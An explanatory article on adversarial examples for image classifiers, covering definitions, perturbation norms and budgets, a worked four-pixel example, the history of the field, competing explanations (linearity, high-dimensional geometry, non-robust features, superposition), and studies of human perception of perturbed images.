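# Adversarial examples for image classifiers, and how much of a network they test

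## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a neural network gives it another label. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) give the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Two research groups independently discovered such images in 2013. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, counted more than 150 papers on the subject from the preceding two years. Adversarial examples matter for testing image classifiers because a network can score very well on an ordinary set of test images and still fail on images almost identical to the ones it got right.

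### Pixels, neurons and scores

A computer represents a greyscale image as a list of brightness values, one for each pixel. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. One step of brightness is then 1/255, or about 0.004.

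A classifier turns this list into a label by passing it through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right label to most of a large collection of labelled images.

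The last layer has one neuron for each class and applies no ReLU. Its outputs, called logits, are the classifier's scores for the classes before any conversion to probabilities. The label is the class with the highest logit. The most important number for testing is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The label is correct as long as the margin is positive, and it changes when the margin falls below zero.

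### A network small enough to work by hand

Real classifiers have far too many neurons for pencil and paper, so a made-up network will serve for the calculations. It takes four pixels, x1 to x4, each between 0 and 1, and chooses between two classes, A and B. It has four hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x3 + 2x4)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5)
- h4 = ReLU(x3 − x4 − 0.5)

The margin for class A is h1 − h2 − 4h3 + 4h4. The label is A when the margin is positive and B when it is negative.

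Our clean image, meaning the unaltered image an attack starts from, is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.44). Then h1 = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38. The sums inside h3 and h4 are −0.5 and −0.44, so ReLU sets both activations to zero. The margin is 1.5 − 1.38 = 0.12, and the network labels the image A. We assume that a person also labels this image A and would still do so after any change of up to 0.03 per pixel.

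The margin's gradient with respect to the input lists the rate at which the margin changes as each pixel changes. At the clean image the gradient is (2, 1, −1, −2), so raising x1 by 0.01 raises the margin by 0.02, and raising x4 by 0.01 lowers it by the same amount. Training also uses gradients, but those measure the effect of changing the weights while the image stays fixed. The four rates hold only while the same neurons stay active. If x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.5, h3 switches on and, with h4 still at zero, the gradient becomes (−2, 5, −1, −2), so raising x1 now counts against class A.

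The pixel-by-pixel difference between an altered image and the clean image is the perturbation. Three measures of its size recur throughout the literature:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root.
- The L0 norm is the number of values that changed at all, however much each one moved.

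Suppose we raise x2 by 0.015 and x3 by 0.02 and leave the other two pixels unchanged. The perturbation is (0, 0.015, 0.02, 0), with an L-infinity norm of 0.02, an L2 norm of 0.025 and an L0 norm of 2. It reduces the margin only from 0.12 to 0.115. Not every small perturbation changes the classification, so an attack has to search for one that does.

The norms suit different kinds of change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) changed the label that the GoogLeNet classifier gave a photograph by altering pixels across the whole image, moving no value by more than 0.007. That is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, after GoogLeNet rescales its inputs. The change is tiny in the L-infinity norm but very large in the L0 norm.

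### The definition

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give a formal definition that fits most of the work in this area. Start from a clean image x on which the network and a person agree. An image x′ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. A person gives x′ the same label as x.
2. The perturbation x′ − x has a norm no greater than some fixed limit.
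3. The network gives x′ a different label from x.

The limit in the second condition is the budget, which papers usually write as epsilon (ε). The person in the first condition is the oracle, the software-testing term for whatever decides the correct answer. Testers cannot ask a person about every image a computer generates, so in practice they use the second condition in place of the first and assume that a small enough perturbation cannot change what an image shows. In the four-pixel network, this assumption is true by stipulation, so with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, any image within 0.03 of the clean one on every pixel and with a negative margin is an adversarial example. Huang and colleagues point out that the definition does not require an adversary, so an image that meets the three conditions by accident also counts.

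An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, which is at least as hard because the logit of the chosen class must exceed every other logit, not only that of the correct class. With two classes, there is no difference. In the security literature, Biggio and Roli call these "error-generic" and "error-specific" attacks, and reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users.

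Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the network's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, keeps this division. Biggio and Roli add a grey-box attacker, who knows what kind of model is in use but not its weights. This attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and attacks the substitute. They also doubt that a black-box attacker ever knows nothing about the system, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and roughly what the training images showed. A tester with access to the network has good reason to choose the white-box setting, because it comes closest to the worst case.

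### Two problems a tester can pose

Given a network and a clean image, a tester can fix the budget in advance and ask whether any perturbation within it changes the label. Or the tester can fix no budget and ask for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack methods, sets out both as optimisation problems. In terms of the margin, and writing δ for the perturbation, they are:

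- Fixed budget: make the margin of x + δ as low as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Minimum norm: make ‖δ‖ as small as possible, subject to the margin of x + δ being below zero.

In both, every pixel of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1, since otherwise the result is not an image.

Biggio and Roli object to the second problem as a test of security. They say the main misconception in the field is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. A real attacker, they argue, would use the whole perturbation budget to push the network into a confident error, because a slight shift of the decision threshold easily stops an image that has only just crossed the boundary. This is a fair description of attackers, and it also applies to any system that rejects low-confidence answers. The objection is weaker for a tester who only counts wrong labels. If the smallest label-changing perturbation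 for an image has norm 0.02, the network can be fooled on that image at every budget above 0.02 and at none below it, so the tester needs only one number per image to count the errors at any fixed budget.

Suppose a network labels four test images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that change their labels measure 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after an attack within the budget, is then 50% at a budget of 0.03 and 25% at 0.06. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, argue for minimum-norm attacks because the smallest perturbations give robust accuracy at any budget. They regard a curve of robustness against budget as a more complete evaluation than a figure for one budget. Biggio and Roli also want such a curve, but would draw it by running maximum-confidence attacks at a series of budgets.

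Usually, nobody can be sure that an attack has found the smallest perturbation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a study of how to combine attacks, notes that different solvers, or one solver with different settings, may return different answers for the same image. The distance an attack finds is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum distance.

### The first discoveries

The idea is older than deep learning. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers showed in 2004 that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, while leaving the message readable. Many still hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool.

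*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, published in 2013 and posted online in 2017) tested that hope. Its attack follows the gradient to lower the classifier's score, up to a maximum distance from the starting point. In one demonstration, it altered an MNIST "3" until a linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that takes a weighted sum of the pixels, classified it as a "7". The altered digit looked only slightly like a 7. The main experiment attacked software that detects malicious PDF files from keyword counts. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get a file past a linear classifier. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, but the paper attributes this to the attack, which stalled for most files because the gradient was close to zero where it started. Far more files got through after the attack was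 given an extra term that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones. Biggio and Roli later described the digit experiment as an attack on nonlinear algorithms, but the 2013 paper specifies a linear support vector machine and tested neural networks only on PDF files.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed the effect for deep networks and images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and coined the term "adversarial example". According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter a label, and expected the object or its background to change visibly. They had no security problem in mind. They posed a targeted minimum-norm problem in the L2 norm and solved it approximately with a standard optimisation routine. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found an adversarial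 example that was hard to tell from the original. For AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

One of their comparisons helps explain why the result attracted so much attention. They added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial perturbations roughly a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. So the network tolerated large random changes better than much smaller changes in certain directions.

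In the second comparison, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. They trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set and fed one network the adversarial examples they had made for the other. The error rate was 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size, which is a modest effect. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. The smallest possible perturbations are therefore largely specific to the network they were made for, but somewhat larger ones transfer much better.

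### Code coverage, and a claim about adversarial images

An adversarial example proves that a network makes a particular error, but it doesn't show how much of the network has been tested. To measure that, some researchers have borrowed from software testing the idea of code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs at least once during the tests. Suppose a program has a faulty branch that runs only when the input is one particular 32-bit number. Each random test has about a one in four billion chance of hitting that number, so the tests could pass for years without running the branch. A coverage report would show that the branch was untested, but it wouldn't show that the lines that did run are correct, because a line can work on a thousand inputs and fail on the next. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks, using neurons in place of lines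 of code, and claimed that adversarial images cover only a small part, 52.3%, of a system's logic.

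## Why a change too small to see can alter the label

The way an adversarial image fools a network partly determines how much of the network it tests. Researchers first guessed that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training images that don't hold for new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, meaning that they behave too much like a plain weighted sum.

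### Many small changes that add up

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn, and an attacker who wants to lower it may change each input by at most ε. The score drops most if the attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by ε and raises every input with a negative weight by ε. Each change lowers the score by ε times the size of that input's weight, so the total drop is ε(|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|). If the weights have average size m, the drop is εmn. The drop therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though the perturbation's L-infinity norm stays at ε.

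In the four-pixel network, the gradient (2, 1, −1, −2) acts as the weights near the clean image. Its absolute values add up to 6, so changing each pixel by only 0.01, in whichever direction lowers the margin, lowers it by 0.06 in total. The earlier perturbation, which was chosen without regard to the gradient's signs, lowered it by only 0.005.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by ε, most of the effects cancel. The average effect is zero, and with weights of equal size the typical effect is εm√n. The table compares the two kinds of change for ε = 0.01 and weights of size 1. Its last column assumes a typical input value of 0.5 and weights whose signs are unrelated to the image, so the clean score also grows only as √n.

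| Number of inputs | Shift with signs set against the weights | Typical shift from random signs | Typical size of the clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 16 |
| 150,000 | 1,500 | 3.9 | 194 |

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. At that size, the attack moves the score by nearly eight times its typical value, so a change of 0.0013 per input, a third of one brightness step, would be enough to reverse the score's sign. The random noise moves the score by a fiftieth of its typical value at every image size.

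Goodfellow and colleagues first tested the idea on logistic regression, a classifier that is a weighted sum. The signed perturbation raised their classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The budget of 0.25 was large, but MNIST digits remain readable because they are almost pure black and white. The same method, using the gradient instead of the weights, made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits. Adding random noise of that size to the training images hardly helped, and the network still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits. This is expected, because random noise almost never lines up with the weights. Training a larger version of the network on adversarial examples reduced the figure to 17.9%.

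The table's last column rests on a strong assumption, because training fits the weights to the images, and a well-fitted score can grow as fast as the attack's effect on it. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example, built for another argument. Each image has 3,072 inputs and is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight noise. A linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per input, because every input carries evidence for the right answer. So a linear score and a large image make adversarial examples possible but do not guarantee them. Something else has to explain why training leaves real networks with a small margin and a large total sensitivity.

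The linear account also depends on networks being linear enough. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which argued for a different view, described the linear account as generally accepted at the time. But a ReLU network is linear only in pieces, and its gradient can change wherever a neuron switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that clean images and their adversarial versions lie in different pieces, and that the path towards the adversarial image tended to cross more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. It does refute the strict version, in which one linear piece contains both images. A looser version survives, because the network's slope can stay roughly the same along a path that crosses many pieces, and the attack needs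 only a roughly constant slope.

### A theorem about untrained networks

Daniely and Mehalel proved in February 2026 that this looser kind of linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples in most convolutional networks, the usual type for images, which apply the same weights at every position in the image. "Most" has a technical meaning here: the theorem concerns networks with random weights, as they are before training. It also requires

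- a fixed number of layers, whose width does not grow too much from one to the next;
- two classes, with the sign of a single output as the label;
- an activation function that is smooth, which rules out ReLU itself but allows smooth versions of it.

Under these conditions, for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, one step along the gradient changes the label with probability at least 95%. The length of the step does not grow with the size of the image. If most input values are not close to zero, the image's Euclidean length ‖x‖ grows like √d, where d is the number of inputs, so the length of the step is of order ‖x‖/√d. For 150,000 inputs, 1/√d is about 0.26%. An unspecified constant multiplies that figure, so the theorem does not give a distance for any particular network.

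In outline, the proof shows that, with high probability, the output is at most a constant a and the gradient's length is at least a constant C. Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by no more than C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Following the gradient downhill for that distance lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The linear account's assumption, in approximate form, is that the gradient barely changes over this distance, and here it is proved.

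Earlier work had reached the same order of distance for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer. A 2025 result for convolutional networks had no restriction on width, but it needed a larger perturbation and gave no method for finding one. The new distance is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random weighted sum usually needs a change of order ‖x‖/√d. The theorem is limited as an explanation because an untrained network has not learned to label images correctly. It shows how sensitive these networks are at the start of training, but not whether or how training changes that sensitivity.

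### Rare errors that are close to everything

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, suspected that adversarial examples arise because, in an input space with many dimensions, even a tiny error rate puts an error close to almost every input. To test this, they invented a task without pictures. Each input is a list of 500 numbers giving a point on one of two spheres, with radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to determine which sphere the point is on.

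A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A search along the surface of the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. That is very close, since the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart. When the space had fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

A theorem in the paper explains the result. Errors are farthest, on average, from the other points on the sphere when they all lie in a single cap around a pole. But in n dimensions nearly all of the sphere's surface lies within a few multiples of 1/√n of the equator, and 1/√n is 0.045 when n is 500. A cap that covers 1% of the surface therefore extends to about 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10 above the equator, and by the paper's approximation the average distance to an error is also about 0.10. Reducing the error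 rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21. No classifier can exceed the average distance that the theorem allows for its error rate, and sixty networks of three designs all came close to that limit, so moving errors appreciably further away on this task would require a vastly lower error rate.

The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one for the spheres, using a network with squared activations and unlimited data. When trained on a million points, the same design made no errors on 20 million random test points but had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier using only the distances between points. With many dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, while a random point on the outer sphere is typically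 about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one, and a small perturbation cannot close that gap. So networks are vulnerable on the spheres because of how they learn the task, and the geometry explains only why the remaining errors are close to typical points.

The argument is much weaker for real images, as Gilmer and colleagues themselves showed. Digits vary far more in some directions than in others, unlike points spread evenly over a sphere. Using this, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST and has an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than its error rate required. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that the sphere result is a warning about geometry and probably does not explain practical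 adversarial examples by itself.

### Patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many adversarial examples come from something the network has learned correctly, whereas the accounts so far treat them as mistakes. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of label × f(x) is positive, meaning that it helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label on clean images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse it with a small change. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does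 not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a wrong class, added a small adversarial perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for instance. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images. It got 63.3% right when the wrong classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, accuracy was 87.9%.

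Only the perturbations usefully linked those images to their new labels, but they might have included faint visible traces of the new class. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. A second version of the experiment is less open to this objection because it gives every image of a class the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. A network that relied on the visible content would then call clean dogs cats, lowering its accuracy on the true labels. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was still 43.7%.

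In the reverse test, Ilyas and colleagues started with a network that adversarial training had made robust, and rebuilt each training image to keep only what this network responded to. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with good accuracy both on clean images and under attack. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the images instead, the newly trained network was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. Changing only the training data was therefore enough to change robustness.

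Nakkiran's reply showed that other adversarial examples carry no such information. He attacked one network while requiring that ten others, trained on the same data, keep giving the right label. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the resulting images fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. He then repeated the mislabelling experiment with these images. A network trained on them got 2.5% of clean images right and gave 75.9% the shifted label, which means it had learned from the visible content. Nakkiran called these adversarial examples "bugs". When he repeated the experiment with the standard attack, the effect was weaker than in the original, with 23.7% or 33.2% correct depending on the norm, so the size of the effect depends on how the perturbations are made.

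His experiment with black and white images supports the same point about training. He gave 10% of the images wrong labels and trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the training set. A change of 0.01 per input then altered the network's label for almost every test image, although a classifier exists for this task that withstands changes of 0.9. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and lost that robustness while memorising the wrong labels. In an answer printed with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist and said they had never meant that all of them come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls those that don't come from useful features "adversarial bugs".

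It is less clear what the useful patterns consist of. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they should be called features. It argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

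### Features that share neurons

A more recent explanation is based on how networks represent features. In this literature, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and how far the activations extend in that direction represents how strongly the feature is present. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. Networks seem to represent many more features than that by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it.

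Interference does little harm on ordinary images because they activate few features at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the direction for "cat", raising each by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the reading for "cat", although the image looks no more like a cat. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear account, but over features inside the network.

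Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Such networks use more superposition when each feature is rarer in the data, so they could control superposition by changing the data. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into separate features. The autoencoder was more accurate on robust versions of the classifier, which suggests that their features overlap less. A multi-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351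 per image, while a single-step attack left it almost unchanged at 128. These are counts of features that the autoencoder recovered, so they don't directly measure how many neurons an attack activates.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made the prediction more exact in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They designed an artificial task in which the correct class of any altered input can be calculated, and used the network's weights to derive which perturbation should work best. The perturbations found by a standard attack closely matched the derived ones in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, its features did not have to overlap, and 1,000 attempts at each limit on perturbation size produced no adversarial examples.

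Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. In such a network, an attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", in line with the overlaps between the classes. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but that network's accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Interference in the last layer therefore explains attacks on heavily compressed networks well, but not attacks on the more accurate network. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. Overlap in earlier layers might still matter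 in the accurate network, but they left most of that question to later work.

### Which explanations compete

The linear account is compatible with all the others. It describes how small changes add up, and the others offer reasons why a network should be so sensitive in particular directions. Its competitor was the early idea that adversarial examples come from extreme nonlinearity. Unlike the others, the linear account predicts that the same budget per pixel becomes more damaging as images get larger, provided the clean margin does not grow equally fast.

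As a full explanation, the geometric account conflicts with the other accounts because it implies that only the error rate determines how far away errors are. No change of architecture or training data could then move errors further away without also making them rarer. But Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial training had already increased robustness on real images without reducing test error. The weaker claim that high dimensions make it easy for rare errors to be nearby is compatible with everything else here.

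The useful-patterns and superposition explanations compete more directly, since the first places the cause in the data and the second in how the network stores what it learned. Only the first predicted in advance that a network could learn to recognise clean images by training on mislabelled adversarial ones. Gorton and Lewis have since proposed that the perturbations carry overlapping mixtures of useful features, which would also explain that result, so the experiment no longer separates the two explanations. A better test would hold the data fixed and give the network more room to store features. If superposition is the cause, this should increase robustness, but if the cause is fragile patterns in the data, the network could still rely on them. Results on the artificial task favoured superposition, but that task contained no fragile patterns, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for controlling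 superposition in a real classifier.

The difference matters to a tester deciding whether results from one network apply to another. Errors that come from useful patterns are likely to recur in other networks trained on similar images, but errors of the kind Nakkiran describes are specific to one network's weights, so only an attack on that network will find them.

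## Choosing which changes count as small

Before running an attack, a tester has to choose a norm and a budget, and decide who will check that the altered images still show the same things as the originals.

### The limit stands in for a person

Testers usually use the budget as the oracle, because altering 10,000 images in 100 ways each produces a million images that nobody has labelled. They give each altered image the label of its clean original. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on the state of the field (Goodfellow, 2018), describes this as propagating labels to nearby points. Pei and colleagues point out that the copied labels stay valid only if the attack keeps to tiny, invisible changes or someone checks the results by hand.

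Goodfellow disagrees that the changes need to be invisible. He wants to test a network on as many inputs as possible, so he would make the budget as large as it can be without changing any image's class. A budget that is too small misses errors on images that people would still find easy, while one that is too large makes some of the labels copied from the original images wrong. For example, if a perturbation turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, the test counts "3" as correct and "5" as an error.

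### The customary budgets

The best-known budgets are those used in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers. For CIFAR-10 they are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm, and for ImageNet 4/255 in the L-infinity norm. An L-infinity attack on a CIFAR-10 image can therefore change every colour value by up to eight brightness steps. Croce and colleagues took these figures from earlier papers, on the grounds that the true label should stay the same within them. The ranking also tests networks at the budgets they were trained to withstand, which helps keep customary budgets in use.

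The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different changes. An image has 3,072 values, so changing each by the full L-infinity budget of 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 0.031 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. An L2 attack can change a single value by 0.5, which is 16 times the L-infinity budget. A network's robust accuracy in one norm therefore can't be converted into a figure for the other.

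*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) collects some evidence about when perturbations begin to change an image's correct label. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of 25/255 can reliably fool people who label the images. On ImageNet, 16/255 can be enough to make a picture of a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. The customary budgets are about a third of the first figure and a quarter of the second, so they probably don't change the correct label of most images, although two findings do not establish a threshold.

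*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises the opposite concern, that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs pick out the altered images almost perfectly. It also reports that gradient-based attacks seem to become easier to detect as resolution rises, and concludes that CIFAR-10 results do not generalise to larger images. This is a good objection if the attacker has to get past a detector. But being detectable doesn't make the labels copied from the original images wrong, so a tester who only wants to find errors can still use 8/255.

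### Where norms and perception disagree

Suppose a digit 1 is a white bar on a black background, 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. If the whole image moves one pixel to the right, hardly anyone would notice, but the 20 pixels along the bar's left edge turn black and the 20 just beyond its right edge turn white. Forty values have changed by 1, so the change has an L2 norm of √40 ≈ 6.3 and an L-infinity norm of 1, the largest possible. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations, and adds that two images from different classes can be very close in norm.

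Goodfellow's lecture gives figures for MNIST. He looked for the closest pair of digits from different classes in each norm, leaving out 1s because many look like 7s. He then added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4, which stayed readable, and compared the size of the noise with these distances.

| Norm | Closest digits from different classes | Noise that leaves the digit readable |
|---|---|---|
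| L0 | 63 | 784 |
| L2 | 2.83 | 4.8 |
| L-infinity | 0.76 | 0.3 |

In the L0 and L2 norms, the noisy 4 is farther from the clean 4 than some digits are from digits of another class. Only the L-infinity norm places the noisy 4 closer to the clean 4 than those digits are to each other. According to Goodfellow, this is because an L-infinity limit stops an attacker from concentrating the change on a few pixels, where it could erase a stroke or draw a new one.

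The table compares random noise with digits from the dataset, so it doesn't show that every change of 0.3 is harmless. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by trying to change what a digit means without exceeding the budget. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for a training image of another class that closely matched the digit after a slight rotation or shift, and used that image to alter the digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

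At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the researcher on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the researcher on 88%. When the program minimised the number of changed pixels instead, it succeeded on 55%, typically by changing about 25 of the 784 pixels. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

These alterations undermined a guarantee about one network, which had been proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it wrongly assumed that perturbations of this size never change the correct label. Training for robustness made networks more likely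 to keep the old label when the digit had changed. Among the digits that people had relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network's label matched the new one in 33% of cases, and the label from a network trained to withstand perturbations of 0.3 never did.

A better measure of distance could reduce the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that finding one that removes it would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. If every image were closer, under some distance, to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, a program could label any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

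Approximate measures have their own weaknesses. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested when people could just notice a difference between two images, and none of the measures it tried matched their answers. The closest was the 3-norm, which cubes the changes where the L2 norm squares them. A popular alternative, LPIPS, compares the activations that two images produce in a trained network. In a study with human judges, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS tracked the visibility of several kinds of attack well. But an attacker can fool that network too. *E-LPIPS* (2019) found images that looked wildly different from the original but were close to it by LPIPS. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) replaced the norm with human judgements during the attack's search, but this requires the human labour that a norm is meant to avoid.

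### What small perturbations do to people

The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that the perturbation has no effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, using perturbations designed to fool ten networks at once. They added a layer in front of each network that imitated the blurring of the human eye. Each pixel could change by up to 32 brightness steps, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough to notice on a screen. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that interrupted further viewing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

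People make mistakes on briefly shown images even when the images are clean, and any disturbance might add more. As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, which preserves its size and texture but hardly affects networks. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the control images. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the class the perturbation was aimed at more often than chance.

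In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimate that the adversarial images raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. This is probably not an independent replication, because every group has the same number of participants as in the 2018 study. Their other experiments were new. In three of them, each with nearly 400 participants, people compared two versions of one picture for as long as they liked. The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps.

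The most convincing of the three experiments showed people two versions of a picture, each perturbed towards a different wrong class. For example, people were asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Their answers to the same pair changed with the class named in the question, so they were not just choosing the sharper or less distorted picture. The effect was real but small. At a budget of 2 steps, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

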